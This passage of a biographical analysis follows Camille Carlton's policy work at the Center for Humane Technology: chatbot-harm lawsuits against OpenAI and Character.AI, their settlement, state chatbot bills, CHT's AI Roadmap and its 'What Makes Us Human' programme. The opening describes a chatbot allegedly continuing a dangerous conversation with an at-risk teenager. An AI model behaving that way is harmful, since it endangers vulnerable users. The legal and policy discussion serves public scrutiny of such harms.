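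OpenAI disputed causation, telling the court in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If the first claim is right, the case is more about whether the safeguard was adequate than whether it existed. A product that repeats a hotline number while continuing a dangerous conversation could still be defectively designed, but it is difficult to prove that the design caused a death when the person was already at risk.

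### Liability law and chatbot bills

Carlton did not think lawsuits were enough. Product-liability law varies between states, and she said on the podcast that the same case might have ended differently in another state. She wanted clearer liability nationwide and laws based on general principles, so that legislators would not need a new bill for every kind of product. She also thought Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, was less relevant to chatbots because the company's own model produces the words.

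On the same podcast, Harris credited "our team" with a federal liability framework that CHT had published. As policy director, Carlton presumably contributed, but how much of it she wrote is undocumented. Mock also spoke publicly about liability, including that December on a podcast episode called "Liability is Not a Dirty Word".

CHT says that seven states introduced chatbot bills in their 2025 sessions, and gives the lawsuits much of the credit. Publicity from the lawsuits probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of wider concern about children and AI. Whether Carlton helped draft any of the bills is undocumented. FIRE objected to several, including a Minnesota bill that would ban under-18s from "recreational" chatbots and California's SB 243, which it said targeted "rewarding" features without defining them. The broad drafting Carlton favours can cover products nobody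 has thought of yet, but, as the objection to SB 243 suggests, companies may not know what it forbids.

### The settlement

Garcia, A.F. and Matthew Raine all testified at the Senate hearing on chatbots on 16 September 2025. The following month, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Bergman said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. A year earlier, Jain had told CHT's listeners that she wanted a moratorium on chatbots for children. Character.AI's restriction gave the plaintiffs' side a version of that without a verdict.

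On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings described a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). They did not disclose the terms, and *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that they contained no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. By July, Character.AI was describing the agreement as a "comprehensive settlement of all claims".

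No jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) notes that the speech question also went unanswered. The lack of a trial was also a setback for Carlton, because a trial could have made public the kind of internal company documents she had spent years arguing outsiders needed. Other plaintiffs may still obtain them. Kentucky sued Character Technologies the day after the settlement filings, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state.

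## Strategy work and the question of what AI does to people, 2026

In the months after the Garcia settlement, Carlton's job and main subject both changed. She had spent more than a year arguing that AI companies should be held accountable for the harm their products cause. In 2026 she turned to the broader question of which parts of human life need protecting from AI and what new rights would protect them.

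### From policy to strategy

CHT appointed Julie Guirado as its new executive director in February 2026. She leads its "strategic direction" across research, media and policy, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Julie Guirado*. About two months later, Carlton became Senior Director of Strategy and Impact. CHT still introduced her as policy director in a podcast episode that Audible dates to 2 April, but an op-ed she wrote was online with her new title by 25 April. CHT may have recorded the episode some time before releasing it, so she could have started slightly earlier. CHT's site listed the new title by 1 May.

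At first CHT changed little in its description of Carlton except her title. She "leads policy strategy" in her biography for MIT Technology Review's 2025 EmTech conference, and CHT's staff page still used that phrase in May 2026. By 20 June, a rewritten CHT biography described her as shaping "organizational strategy" and producing "strategies, ideas, and campaigns" to influence policy, public understanding and industry practice. It also listed "what it means to be human in the age of AI" first among her subjects, whereas the older version mentioned her interest in human dignity only near the end.

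So her job seems to have moved from running policy work towards choosing CHT's themes and presenting them to the public. But publicity biographies are weak evidence of someone's daily work, and Guirado presumably has the final say on strategy. CHT does not appear to have named another policy director, and Carlton may have kept some of that work. The latest dated page with her new title is an event listing from late July, and there is no public sign that she had changed jobs again by early December 2026.

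### The AI Roadmap

Carlton's last documented appearance as policy director was on the 2 April podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT). She and her colleague Pete Furlong presented The AI Roadmap, a CHT report on how companies should build AI and how governments should control it. Unlike Carlton, Furlong has an engineering background. He studied mechatronics and developed hardware for robots and drones before working at the Tony Blair Institute, according to CHT's page *Pete Furlong*. The host also credited "a lot of other team members" with the report, so it is unclear which parts Carlton wrote.

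Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* sets out seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently.
2. They owe the public a duty of care.
3. AI design should put human well-being at its centre.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
5. Innovation should not come at the expense of people's rights and freedom.
6. Countries should agree on limits to AI.
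7. Society should balance the power that AI gives a few companies and individuals.

The report recommends changes to norms, laws and product design. Furlong said that these changes reinforce one another. When attitudes change, people demand stronger laws, the laws push companies towards safer designs, and safer products shape what people experience.

On liability, for example, CHT wants the public to accept the argument from Garcia's case that AI is a product and its maker is responsible for harm. Furlong pointed to the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley that would define AI as a product in federal law. Companies that expect to pay for harm would then have a reason to design more carefully. Furlong liked this approach partly because it needs few detailed rules, and he compared AI safeguards with seat belts and airbags. But US regulators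 eventually required both devices by name, so the comparison supports detailed rules.

Carlton explained the proposal that people should not "humanize" AI. She objected to designing chatbots that speak in the first person, display an ellipsis as though thinking, or have a personal backstory. She also wanted to rule out legal personhood for AI, because she worried that someone harmed by a chatbot might have to sue the chatbot, which has no money to pay damages, instead of its maker. Harris said on the same episode that nine states had introduced bills to restrict AI personhood.

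Her worry is reasonable, but legal personhood for an AI would not automatically free its maker from liability. Employees are legal persons, and their employers still have to pay for much of the harm employees do at work. Legislators could apply a similar rule to AI.

Another proposal was independent safety testing before release, backed by audits and whistleblower protections. Carlton said AI companies "can't grade their own homework". The proposal extends her argument in *Science* that outsiders need access to what companies know, because it would give testers that access before the public used the product. Furlong cited a bipartisan whistleblower bill from Senator Chuck Grassley as a start.

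The ideas about jobs are much less developed. Furlong suggested taxes that favour spending on workers over replacing them, more apprenticeships, and payments from AI companies to help displaced workers. He admitted that no single policy would solve the problem. CHT's guiding rule that AI should augment labour, not replace it, is also hard to apply, because software that augments one accountant enough to do the work of three may replace two others.

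The Roadmap has attracted little published criticism. The closest to a rival view comes from the think tank ITIF, which had earlier attacked the comparison between AI and social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She thinks that age verification, content restrictions and bans have proved ineffective for social media. She also fears that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced could create a patchwork of laws that would be hard to comply with and might not protect children.

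CHT and ITIF both want transparency, but they disagree about the patchwork of state AI laws. Carlton said on the podcast that companies had "weaponized" the idea of a patchwork in 2025 to push for a moratorium on state laws, with no federal law to replace them. She also rejected the claim that state laws would help China. Most of the bills covered things like chatbots, she said, and she could not see how a chatbot helped the United States compete.

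That is a good answer for an app that offers AI companions. It is less convincing for general-purpose chatbots, because the models behind them also write software and do research. It also does not address the cost of complying with dozens of different laws. Furlong came closer to conceding the point when he said the country would eventually need federal standards.

Near the end, the host asked each of them which change mattered most. Furlong chose clear accountability for companies. Carlton chose what she called "the opposite side", meaning rights and protections for people, including at work and over their privacy. She wanted accountability too, but her answer fits the work she was moving into.

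### AI and What Makes Us Human

CHT had launched a programme on those rights at the start of the year. Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026) introduces "AI and What Makes Us Human", which examines five areas of life:

- **Relationships.** A chatbot that is always available and always agrees may make friends and relatives seem like too much trouble.
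- **Cognitive capacities.** People who hand whole tasks to AI may lose the skill of working things out, and their ideas may become more alike.
- **Inner worlds.** This means private thoughts, feelings and beliefs. A product that serves as assistant, companion and therapist can combine what a user tells it in each role, so a question about a symptom could affect the insurance plans that person is later sold.
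- **Identities.** Deepfakes can show people doing things they never did. They also make it easier for someone to deny what they really did.
- **Work and contributions.** Companies trained their models on people's writing, art and research, often without payment, and are using them to build systems meant to replace human workers.

CHT traces all five to the business incentives it had already criticised in social media. Deepfakes have plainly hurt people, but the harm to thinking is less certain. CHT refers to "early research" that "raised questions" about this harm, but states a few paragraphs later that AI products "decrease our cognitive abilities".

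In the spring, CHT brought in outside experts to work out what protections people need. Carlton spoke for the group in CHT's *Announcing the "Preserving What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI" Working Group*, where she said that regulating companies was "just one part of the equation" and that people also needed new rights. The twelve members included Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke; Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI; and Rebecca Winthrop, an education specialist at the Brookings Institution. It is unclear whether Carlton chaired the meetings or helped write the report.

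The group examined the five areas in April, and its report was out by 2 September. Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human* gives one "mandate" for each area:

- The law should prohibit dangerous and deceptive human-like designs.
- AI products should prompt people to think, and should not do the thinking for them by default.
- AI should not monitor or steer people's thoughts and emotional states.
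- Companies should not copy or use anyone's identity without consent.
- AI systems should augment human work, not replace it.

The identity mandate would be the easiest to turn into law, because consent is a familiar legal test and, by Harris's count, 45 states had already acted on sexually explicit deepfakes. The ban on steering thoughts would be much harder to write, because a useful answer also changes what someone thinks, and legislators would need to distinguish manipulation from ordinary explanation.

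The report's most interesting idea is that effort, which it calls friction, has value of its own. While the lawsuits concerned products that allegedly did something terrible, this idea applies to products that work well. A student who gets an excellent essay from a chatbot still misses whatever writing it would have taught them. But people have been glad to give up many kinds of effort, such as washing clothes by hand, and they disagree about which kinds are worth keeping. The mandate on thinking partly avoids this problem because it concerns defaults, so users can presumably still ask for the finished answer.

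Carlton had written in her April op-ed that CHT was "crafting a new bill of rights", but the mandates mostly impose duties on companies. The difference matters in practice because it affects who can enforce the rule. A right usually lets the injured person go to court, while a regulator may be the only one able to enforce a duty. Otherwise the difference may be only a matter of wording, since a person's right not to be copied is also a company's duty not to copy.

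Readers of CHT's newsletter raised other objections when CHT announced the group. One asked where the artists and writers were. The final list has none, though it includes philosophy, and at least five of the twelve members are legal academics. Another reader argued that new norms and protections would not change the companies' incentives, which is an awkward criticism for CHT because it has always blamed incentives. Its best reply is that a duty of care backed by damages changes what is profitable, but a norm without a penalty probably would not.

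### The TEDxMiami talk

Carlton presented these ideas to a general audience on 14 May 2026 in a TEDx talk called "The Future of Human Meaning". The event took place at the New World Center in Miami Beach, and the other speakers included the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, according to Miami and Beaches' *TEDxMiami*. CHT's June biography calls it a "TED Talk", but independent local organisers run TEDx events under licence from TED.

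The most detailed public account is Recall's software-generated summary. Her main idea was the "messy middle", the period when a powerful technology is already in use but society has not yet agreed on rules for it. She compared AI with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and said that earlier periods of this kind had led to free expression, workers' rights and privacy. She argued that AI differed because it affects more of life and can reach billions of people quickly.

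Her op-ed added the example of the Kodak camera. In 1890, two years after Kodak began selling it, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article calling for a legal right to privacy. The article took time to have an effect. New York's highest court refused to recognise such a right in 1902, and the state legislature created a limited one the following year.

The history supports Carlton's claim that protections can arrive long after a technology does. It gives less reason to think that the first rules will be good, because European governments responded to the printing press with licensing and censorship long before they protected free expression. Her argument also has some tension in it, because if AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies, society's eventual success in coping with those is only modest reassurance.

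She proposed three steps for getting through the messy middle:

1. Name the intangible parts of human life that people want to protect.
2. Campaign for new rights and protections in law.
3. Agree on norms within communities about where AI belongs.

The Roadmap also includes norms and laws. These steps leave out product design, probably because few people in the audience could change how a chatbot works. But they could talk about it with their families or at a school, and Carlton had said on the podcast that "culture is upstream from politics".

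One of the two statistics Recall attributes to the talk is that about three in four teenagers have used chatbots for companionship. This probably comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, in which 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, so the 72% figure is weak evidence of how many were replacing their friends.

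The other is that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency each week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or around 560,000 people if it had 800 million users. The number is large enough to justify careful design, but it does not show that ChatGPT caused these users' condition, since any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis.

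Carlton also discussed the programme in New York with David Ryan Polgar, founder of the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. The nonprofit's event page, *AI and What Makes Us Human, a Fireside Chat with Camille Carlton*, gives no date for the conversation. The page was online by 25 July and advertises a summit on 29 October, so the conversation probably took place in the summer or early autumn of 2026.

According to the event description, a decade of recommendation algorithms has narrowed people's tastes and made the same songs and restaurants popular everywhere, and AI companies now turn people's words, habits and relationships into data to predict even more of what people want. All Tech Is Human probably wrote that text, but the concern is close to Carlton's earliest subject, in the *Science* article, when she wanted researchers to be able to see how such systems worked.
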